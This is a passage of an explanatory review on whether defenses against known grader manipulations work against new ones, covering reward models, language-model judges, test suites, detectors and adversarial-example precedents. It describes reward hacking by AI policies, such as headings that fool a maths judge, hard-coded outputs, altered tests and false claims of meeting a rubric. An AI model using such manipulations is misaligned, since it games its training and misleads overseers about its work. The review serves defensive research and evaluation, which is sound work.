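# Do Defenses Against Known Grader Manipulations Work Against New Ones?

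## Graders, manipulations, and what counts as a new one

A grader automatically scores an AI system's output. Developers of large language models use graders to compare finished models and to train new ones. During training, the model produces answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Graders make systematic errors, and a manipulation is a feature of an output that raises its score without making the work better. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns manipulations during training.

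Most defenses are built from collected outputs that fooled a grader. They block those outputs, flag them or train the grader to reject them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe existing defenses as largely static: they typically require advance knowledge of the misleading feature, or they repair the grader once and do not monitor later training. Whether such a defense also works against manipulations that nobody had collected depends a good deal on what "new" means.

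### Three kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the score. Developers train it on preference pairs: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard loss for one pair, the loss being the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

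$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $r_\theta$ is the score given by the reward model, which has adjustable weights $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, it gives the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers $y_c$. When the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

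The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and only for pairs that someone compared. It doesn't determine the score of a response unlike any in the data, such as a wrong answer with a random encyclopedia sentence in the middle, but the reward model still gives that response a score.

A language-model judge needs no such training, although developers often fine-tune one for the job. It is a language model with instructions to evaluate. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, where $X_n$ is the set of $n$ outputs under evaluation, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, examples), $P_\theta$ is the model and $R$ is the result: a score, a ranking or a choice. In maths training the judge usually sees a question, a reference answer and one response, and replies yes or no, which becomes a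 reward of 1 or 0. For open-ended work it often goes through a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the common formula

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

in which $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers criterion $k$ satisfied and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. With weights 5, 3 and 2, a response that satisfies only the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

A test suite runs the model's code on known inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some setups reward the fraction passed. Rule-based checkers for maths answers work similarly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that these checkers often reject correct answers, more so as the model improves, while model-based checkers are more accurate on fixed test data but easier to manipulate during training. Test suites can be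 manipulated too. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives a taxonomy in which models hard-code the expected outputs, alter the tests, or overwrite the function that computes the verdict.

### Training on the scores

The model in training is called the policy. In its usual form, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

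The policy is $\pi_\phi$, with weights $\phi$. The first term is the average ($\mathbb{E}$) of the grader's score $R$ over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and responses $y$ that the policy writes. The second term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\phi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's responses, so it grows when the policy often writes things that the starting model would rarely write. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the second term penalizes drift.

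How much protection that penalty gives depends on its strength, $\beta$. Suppose the starting model produces an empty response once in 10,000 tries, and the grader gives that response a reward of 1 and every other response 0.2. The textbook shows that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy gives the empty response 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$, 23% with $\beta = 0.1$, and about 0.5% with $\beta = 0.2$. A strong penalty can therefore suppress a rare manipulation. But it penalizes all departures from the starting model in the same way, including the improvements that training is meant to produce, and it does little about a manipulation that the starting model already commits often.

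Some recipes leave the penalty out, including the one Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to train small policies against language-model judges. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several responses to the same prompt and pushes the policy towards those that score above the group's average. The size of the push is the response's distance from that average divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight earns a reward, its push is 2.47; if six do, each gets a push of 0.54. Honest attempts mostly fail on a hard prompt, so a manipulated response may be the only one rewarded, and it then gets the full 2.47. Lyu and colleagues saw policies take up manipulations only on hard prompts.

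### Manipulations and the defenses against them

In a simple case, a policy submits only a heading that announces a solution, and a judge that compares maths answers with a reference marks it correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They noticed it when a policy in training had collapsed into such responses, and its score rose even though the responses contained no mathematics.

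Most cases are less clear-cut, because a higher-scoring response may also be somewhat better. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) therefore compares two runs of an agent on the same task only if both end with the same goals met and the same goals credited to the agent, so any extra score for one run is inflation. The manipulated runs scored 0.25 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, under a scoring rule that rewards the best state ever reached, even if the agent later undid it.

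An attack family is a group of manipulations that work in the same way. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) distinguishes small edits to characters and words, token swaps guided by the grader's gradients, plausible-looking swaps suggested by a second language model, and insertions of whole unrelated sentences. The gradient-guided swaps require access to the grader's weights.

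Defenses come in five kinds, which act at different points. An input filter acts before the text reaches the grader. It may reject text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, or it may re-tokenize the text, splitting the words into different tokens so that a carefully tuned string loses its effect. Al Masoud and colleagues note that re-tokenization is among the more effective defenses but makes the judge worse on honest inputs.

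A detector is a separate classifier that flags outputs as manipulated. Beigi and colleagues' detector takes the reward model's internal state as input and returns a number $A$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the response is genuine. Training then replaces the reward $R$ with $R \cdot A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets how strongly a low $A$ reduces the reward. With $\gamma = 1$, a response with $R = 0.9$ and $A = 0.1$ earns a reward of 0.09.

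Hardening retrains or edits the grader so that it stops rewarding manipulations. Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the reward model's loss whenever an edited response outscores its clean original. An ensemble combines several graders in the hope that no single manipulation will fool them all. In one experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues review, individual defenses failed against 32% to 67% of attacks, while committees of seven dissimilar models failed against 10% to 19%.

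The remaining option is to change what the scoring rule rewards. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that learned to claim that its responses met the rubric when they lacked the requested derivation. Late in training, the judge gave full marks to all eight responses on 41.2% of prompts. Regrading required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and removed credit for any criterion where the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

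### Four degrees of novelty

A manipulation can be new to a defense in four ways. It may be new wording within a known family, or it may belong to a new family. Someone may have found it by searching against the defended grader, or the policy may arrive at it during training without anyone searching for it.

An invented defense shows how far the answers can diverge. A team discovers that its maths judge accepts responses consisting of a stock opening phrase. It collects 5,000 of them, labels them wrong and retrains the judge. Then it tests:

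| Test | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| The collected phrases | 60% succeed | 0% |
| New wording: other opening phrases | 58% | 3% |
| New family: unrelated text added to a wrong answer | 35% | 33% |
| Search against the judge, 500 tries per answer | 95% | 80% |
| Policy trained for 300 steps | manipulation takes over at step 90 | none takes over |

The defense generalizes to new wording but does almost nothing against the new family, and a determined searcher still gets through four times in five. The training run is nevertheless clean. A paper could report any one of these rows accurately, but readers would form quite different impressions of the defense depending on which row it reported.

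The last two rows may be consistent with each other. Search might turn up an odd string of tokens that passes the judge 90% of the time, but a policy that would write this string once in a billion responses will in practice never collect the reward. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of responses per training step, times the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. In all 12 of their main runs where some manipulation took hold, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. When they blocked one pattern by rule in four further runs, a different pattern took over each time. However, they had planted the patterns in the policy's earlier training data, and control policies without the planted examples took up none of them within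 300 steps.

A patch sometimes holds in training. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test environment for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its answers until the judge wrongly passed them. Adding a style check stopped this in follow-up runs.

Each kind of novelty has its own test. A static attack set is a fixed collection of manipulations gathered before anyone tests the defense. It can cover new wording, or a new family if its makers include one. In a held-out family test, researchers exclude a whole family while they build the defense, then attack with that family. An adaptive attack is a search for manipulations aimed at the defended grader. Success rates for static sets and adaptive attacks can differ greatly, even in small experiments. In Yang and colleagues' study, manipulations built against another scoring rule succeeded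 on 1 of 15 tasks for each of two language-model judges. When the same attack generator targeted each judge directly, manipulations succeeded on 4 of 14 tasks for one judge and 3 of 15 for the other.

Held-out family tests have their own weakness, because the result depends on where someone draws the boundaries between families. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, sort manipulations of coding tasks into 54 categories. Quan and colleagues merge that scheme into a taxonomy of six. A defense that learns from 53 of the 54 categories and stops the last one has passed a held-out family test under the first scheme, but under the second it may only have faced new wording of a family it had already seen.

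### How to measure a defense

If a judge accepts 92 of 100 correct answers and 8 of 100 wrong ones, its correct-acceptance rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) is 92%, and its false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) is 8%. Papers on judges call these the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Both matter, since a judge that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of 0% but is useless.

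An attacker then adds a manipulation to the 92 wrong answers that the judge had rejected, and 46 of them pass. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a manipulated output gets the score it should not get, so here it is 50%. If the attacker had manipulated all 100 wrong answers and the original 8 had still passed, the rate would be 54%, but 8 of those percentage points would come from answers that had passed without manipulation.

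Choices like this one make success rates hard to compare across papers. Yang and colleagues report two success rates for the same run, 10 of 15 and 10 of 18, because their generator produced no valid attack for three of the 18 tasks. Tamber and colleagues count a word swap as successful only if a rejected response then scores higher than the chosen one, but count an inserted sentence as successful if the score rises at all. They also warn that a smaller search budget makes a grader look more robust than it is; theirs allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each.

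Detectors need different measures, such as the share of manipulated outputs they flag and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest outputs they flag. A detector that flags 80 of 100 manipulated outputs and 50 of 1,000 honest ones catches 80% of manipulations at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If only 100 of 10,000 outputs are manipulated, the same detector, at the same rates, flags 80 manipulated outputs and 495 honest ones.

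Both rates depend on the threshold for flagging. AUC (also written AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random manipulated output as more suspicious than a random honest one, and guessing gives 0.5. If three manipulated outputs get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the manipulated output ranks higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

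A detector with a high AUC can still miss more than half of manipulations at a low false-alarm rate. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a language model checked the records of coding agents for manipulation. With the agent's reasoning visible, the AUC was 0.97 and the detector caught 82% of manipulations at a 5% false-alarm rate. With all the agent's commentary removed, the AUC fell only to 0.92, but that share fell to 44%. Quan and colleagues also warn that when datasets are pooled, a detector can get a good AUC by telling easy manipulations in one dataset from easy honest outputs in another.

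When the policy itself finds the manipulation, there is no list of attack attempts to count. *Rubric Dropout* has two judges grade the policy's responses every 20 training steps: the training judge, which supplies the reward, and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores increasingly exceed the stronger judge's, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so a small gap is only weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the training judge.

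### Three views

Researchers disagree about how well defenses work against new manipulations. Some think defenses stop little beyond the attacks their builders knew about. Others think that training a grader on sufficiently varied attacks also protects it against attacks that were not in the training data. A third group focuses on the scoring rule, which they think should give a manipulated output no more reward than honest work.

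## The view that defenses stop only the attacks they were built for

People who expect defenses to fail against new manipulations argue mostly from the history of image classifiers. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a category, such as "truck" or "cat". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong category. Manipulating a grader is fairly similar, because it raises the score without improving the work. Researchers have been proposing defenses against adversarial examples, and breaking them, for more than a decade.

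Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The $L_\infty$ distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $L_1$ distance is the sum of all the changes, and the $L_2$ distance is the straight-line distance. A defense's threat model is the set of changes that its designers want it to withstand, such as every change with an $L_\infty$ distance of at most 0.031, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right when an attacker makes the most damaging change within the threat model. In practice, researchers estimate it with the best attack they have, so the estimate is too high if that attack is weak.

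### Three rounds of broken defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST (greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of ten kinds of object). They first used a strong attack that targeted only the classifier, and six detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed. They then attacked the classifier and detector together, and all ten detectors failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on MNIST.

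Two of these detectors had learned from collected adversarial examples, as many detectors of grader manipulations learn from collected manipulations. On MNIST they caught 98.5% and 98% of adversarial examples made from pictures they had never seen. Attacks designed to evade the detector as well as the classifier succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed against an undefended classifier. Even without access to the defended classifier, an attacker who trained a copy on separate data and attacked the copy got past the original 98% of the time. The 98.5% detection rate was accurate, but only for new pictures under an old attack. The equivalent for a grader would be a detector that recognizes known manipulations in new wording but misses new manipulations.

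Another detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

Carlini and Wagner considered one of the ten detectors "not completely broken". It ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack they designed for it. A redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 it needed changes five times as large, which people still could not see. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was moderately robust.

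*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The designers claimed robustness even against attackers with full access to the network. Such attackers usually compute the gradient, which is how the classifier's error changes with each pixel, and move every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Seven of the nine defenses depended on making the gradient useless, through rounding, randomness or very long chains of computation. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker only needed another way to estimate the gradient to find them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

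One of the six replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when pixel values were changed by up to 0.031, and 80% when they also trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, which reduced accuracy to 0% and 30%. Training on adversarial examples without the encoding gave 47%, so adding the encoding made the defense weaker. The designers had trained the combined defense against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist that attack.

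Almost no designers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences to illustrate a range of ideas, and circumvented all thirteen. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of most of the defenses to that of a baseline model. They did not exclude any defense for resisting their attacks, and they needed no new attack techniques. Many designers had tested their defenses with adaptive attacks that broke earlier ones, without adjusting the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues do not call the underlying ideas worthless, and they allow that some versions may add robustness, but a designer would have to demonstrate this with a strong adaptive attack.

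The pattern has since recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to twelve defenses. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### What one detector had fitted

One of the ten detectors in the 2017 study used principal component analysis, which converts the 784 pixel values of an MNIST picture into 784 new numbers, called components, ordered by how much they vary across the training pictures. The first components capture broad differences between digits, and the last ones hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel designed the detector after noticing that adversarial examples have unusually large values on the last components. On MNIST, it caught attacks that were not designed to evade it.

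Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result and then examined the last components. An MNIST digit is centered in a 28-by-28 grid, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack changes pixels everywhere, including the border, so the detector was in effect catching attacks by checking whether the border was blank.

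That is true of MNIST but not of adversarial examples in general. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on these components. On MNIST, they evaded the detector by leaving the last components unchanged.

Detectors of grader manipulations could easily make the same mistake. If every manipulated answer in the training data were short, a detector might learn to flag short answers. It would do well on more examples from the same collection but miss a manipulated answer of normal length. Quan and colleagues warn about this kind of error in detectors that learn differences between pooled datasets.

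### Robustness to one attack and weakness to another

Poor testing alone could explain the record so far, and Tramèr and colleagues call the problem methodological. But some results suggest that even a well-tested defense would struggle with attacks outside its threat model.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. Their setting is a simple classification task in which the correct answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the classifier sees $d+1$ numbers, or features:

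$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The feature $x_0$ is a strong clue, correct with probability $p_0$. Each of the other $d$ features is a very weak clue, a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted towards the right answer by a small amount $\eta$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how informative the weak clues are when combined.

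With $d = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, $\eta$ is 0.02. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is right 95% of the time. An $L_\infty$ attacker who may shift every feature by $2\eta = 0.04$ cannot turn a 1 into a $-1$, so this classifier is safe from that attack. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can use all of it to flip the sign of $x_0$, and so wins every time.

A classifier that ignores $x_0$ and adds up the weak features has the opposite problem. When $y = +1$, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, and the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. The $L_1$ attacker can lower the sum by 2, which barely changes the accuracy. The $L_\infty$ attacker can lower it by $10{,}000 \times 0.04 = 400$, which moves the average from 200 to $-200$ and cuts the accuracy to 2.3%.

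Tramèr and Boneh prove that no combination of the features avoids this. With these budgets, every classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2 when averaged over the two attacks, so none does better than always answering $+1$. They prove a similar, slightly weaker bound for $L_\infty$ noise paired with small rotations and shifts. The task is far simpler than classifying real pictures, as they point out, so the proof shows that such conflicts can exist but not how severe they are in practice.

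In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on $L_\infty$ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes for each picture, and to 8.7% when the choice was between $L_\infty$ changes and rotations with shifts. Training on both kinds of attack in each pair raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. The first could have reached 66.2% if robustness to $L_\infty$ changes did not conflict with robustness to $L_1$ changes. That conflict lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, whereas leaving $L_1$ attacks out of training lowered it by about 45. These results are quite encouraging for a defender who knows both attacks, but about as bad as the pessimists expect for one who knows only the first.

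A defense built for both attacks was still weaker against a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with some noise, keeping the total within a shared budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

### Attacks kept out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran what amounts to a large held-out family test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 classifiers on attacked pictures from 100 ImageNet categories. They tested how well training on $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ changes carried over to six other attacks: $L_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to the picture's JPEG encoding, and artificial fog, snow and textured noise. They optimized each attack against the classifier. For snow, they adjusted the intensity and direction of randomly placed flakes to mislead it.

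Their score for an attack $A$ compares the classifier with the best that training on $A$ itself achieved:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon_k$. $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached at that strength by training on $A$. A score near 100 means the classifier does about as well against the attack as one trained on it.

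| Attacks used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Score against $L_\infty$ | Average score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, strength 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$ (16) and $L_2$ (4,800) together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

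Raising the $L_\infty$ training strength from 4 to 16 increased the score against $L_\infty$ attacks by 17 points but lowered the held-out score by about 5. A developer who measured only $L_\infty$ robustness would have unknowingly picked the classifier that did worse against unforeseen attacks.

The same table is evidence against the view that protection never carries over. Training on $L_2$ changes raised the held-out average from 14.0 to 50.7. It helped substantially against warping, snow and textured noise, which look nothing like $L_2$ noise, but not against fog. Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defenses provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks", which seems too harsh for a defense that gets about halfway to purpose-built training. Adding $L_\infty$ attacks to $L_2$ training doubled the computation and gained only 0.2 points, but both are fairly similar kinds of pixel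 noise, so the comparison is a poor test of whether variety helps.

Later, *MultiRobustBench* (2023) evaluated 16 defended classifiers against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but there was very little progress in the worst case, and every classifier did worse than random guessing against its worst-case attack. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a more hopeful result. Training against a broad set of changes, bounded by a neural network's measure of visual similarity, produced a defense that generalized to unforeseen threat models. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several threats, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles, and describes the gains from all of them as limited.

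### Detection is almost as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computing time, a classifier that detects and refuses inputs manipulated by changes up to a given size can be turned into one that classifies inputs correctly despite changes up to half that size. Detectors for graders rely on a similar hope that flagging a suspicious answer is easier than scoring it correctly.

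The theorem concerns detectors, meaning classifiers that can also reject an input. A detector is robust on a picture $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered picture within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting an unaltered picture counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything. Suppose a detector is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of unaltered pictures and fails to be robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on a share $\beta$. Then one can construct from it a classifier that cannot reject, is wrong on at most a share $\alpha$ of unaltered pictures, and fails to be robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at most a share $\beta$.

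The construction runs the detector on a possibly altered picture. If the detector returns a label, the construction uses that label. If the detector rejects the picture, the construction searches all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

To see why this works, suppose pictures lie on a line, with the original at 0, and the detector is robust up to distance 10. An attacker moves the picture to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches everything within 5 of that point, from $-1$ to 9, for a picture the detector accepts. It will find one, because the original is in this range and the detector accepts it. Every picture in the range is also within 10 of the original, so the detector correctly labels any picture it accepts there.

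Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$, although the detector may reject more unaltered pictures. Both constructions require searching every picture in a neighbourhood, which is not feasible for a neural network, so neither gives a practical defense.

Tramèr checked the published results of 14 detectors by translating them into the classifiers they imply. In 12 cases, the implied classifier was far more robust than any known one. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Either such results reflected a large, unreported breakthrough in classification, or the attacks used to test the detectors were too weak. Tramèr thinks the second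 explanation is likelier, since most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks.

The inference has a gap, because unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts this, citing evidence that a lack of data limits current classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, but his judgement is not part of the proof. Results for certified defenses, whose designers prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, are consistent with the theorem. One certified classifier reaches 39% robust accuracy at an $L_\infty$ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. Tramèr gives this agreement less weight because extra computing time plausibly helps with certification.

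Under the theorem, good detectors are possible only if good classifiers are too. The theorem applies only to true distance measures, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts adjoining altered pixels, lacks this property, so the theorem does not cover them.

For text, the number of word edits between two answers is a distance in the mathematical sense, so the main construction should carry over to an attacker who may change, for example, ten words. It hardly applies to a policy that writes a manipulated answer from scratch, because there is no honest original nearby with a known grade. The theorem also compares a detector and a classifier that see the same input, so a detector that reads an agent's reasoning can outperform a grader that sees only the final answer without contradicting the theorem.

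### The same cycle in essay scoring

Automated essay scoring is an older and closer precedent, since the software grades written work. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scores essays like those written for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) examined how the program might misjudge essays if a testing organization relied on it alone. One weakness involved a kind of repetition. To counter this one known manipulation, newer versions flag essays that contain it and send them straight to human raters, according to a later summary, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

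As American states brought automated scoring into their school assessments, Higgins and Heilman's *Managing What We Can Measure* (2014) argued that its susceptibility to gaming needed systematic investigation. A related ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming* (2019), describes a procedure that scores a set of responses, transforms each one, and estimates how vulnerable the scoring engine is. This is much better than waiting for complaints, but it measures vulnerability only to strategies that somebody has thought of and turned into a transformation.

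The BABEL Generator was a harder case. Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it to show that essay-scoring programs reward proxies, countable features that stand in for good writing. His paper *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes how incoherent prose with the right proxies could earn high scores from several programs. His web page *BABEL Generator* presents e-rater's scores for 38 generated essays, half on a general issue and half analysing a short argument. Perelman takes the scores as evidence that e-rater grades the two tasks in almost the same way.

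ETS responded with a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, call such work "often an iterative process", in which developers evaluate new strategies as they come to light. Their later patent, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023), describes a classifier built from computer-generated nonsense and good-faith essays. Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because BABEL was a research tool that students could not use. Perelman had wanted to show that students could put the same proxies into any essay by other means.

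The detector does its stated job, but nothing about how it was made suggests it would catch a student who pads a weak essay by hand. Only a test on nonsense from other sources could settle that. The precedent is weaker evidence than the image experiments because it includes no comparable measurement of how the program performed against a strategy its developers had not seen. It does show that experienced developers with a commercial interest in a lasting fix added defenses one strategy at a time.

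### What held up

Athalye and colleagues failed to break two of their nine defenses, both of them forms of adversarial training. The better known is due to Madry and colleagues, who put the search for attacks inside the training loop:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell\big(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta\big) \Big]$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is its loss on picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\delta$ changes each of the picture's $N$ pixel values by at most $\epsilon$. Training searches for the most damaging change to each picture (the inner maximum) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures (the outer minimum). The search is repeated as the classifier improves. Most of the failed defenses did nothing comparable or relied on a weaker search.

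Athalye and colleagues reduced this adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47% with changes of up to 0.031, compared with 0% for an undefended classifier. They could not invalidate the claims made by the defended classifier's designers. Three years later, Tramèr called adversarial training the only empirical defense to have held up over time, and put the best robust accuracy at roughly 79% for changes of up to 4/255, about half as large. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as robust, but adds that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not transfer to other threat models.

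Certified defenses go further by proving that no change within a given distance can alter the answer. According to the same assessment, these distances are typically smaller than changes that people fail to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack designed specifically to get around certified defenses. If the proof is correct, such an attack can succeed only with changes larger than the certified distance.

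These successes complicate the claim that defenses stop only the attacks they were built for. Madry and colleagues' classifier resisted attacks that nobody had invented when they trained it, including those that broke competing defenses, as long as the changes stayed within the bound. It was built to resist a precisely described set of changes, which is much larger than a list of known attacks. A grader's developer could do the same for, say, replacing up to ten words with synonyms, by searching that set throughout training. But nobody has a comparable description of every bad answer that a policy might write, so a new family of attacks can fall outside the set a grader was trained to resist.

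### How grading differs from image classification

A developer of graders can accept all this evidence and still doubt that it applies to graders. Attackers in the image studies usually had the network's weights and could adjust a single picture thousands of times. A policy in training receives only its scores, and a weakness it never encounters does no damage. Robust accuracy counts such weaknesses anyway, so it may be too strict a standard for graders.

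Other differences make graders harder to defend than image classifiers. An adversarial image must stay close to an original, and adversarial training and certification were possible only because of this constraint. A policy can change the length, structure and content of its answer at once. The penalty on drift from the starting model limits how improbable its answers become, but not how far they are from honest ones. A successful attack also has larger consequences, because a rewarded manipulation becomes more frequent with each training step, while fooling an image classifier produces one wrong label.

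Unlike the owner of a public classifier, the developer of a grader controls the attacker. They can stop the training run, read the policy's answers, repair the grader and restart from an earlier copy. This may make it tolerable to repair defenses one attack at a time. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) takes a similar approach for classifiers, building on adversarial training to adapt a defended model as new kinds of attack appear. But developers can start repairs only after someone notices the new attack, which will not be visible in the grader's own scores.

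## The view that training on varied attacks protects against new ones

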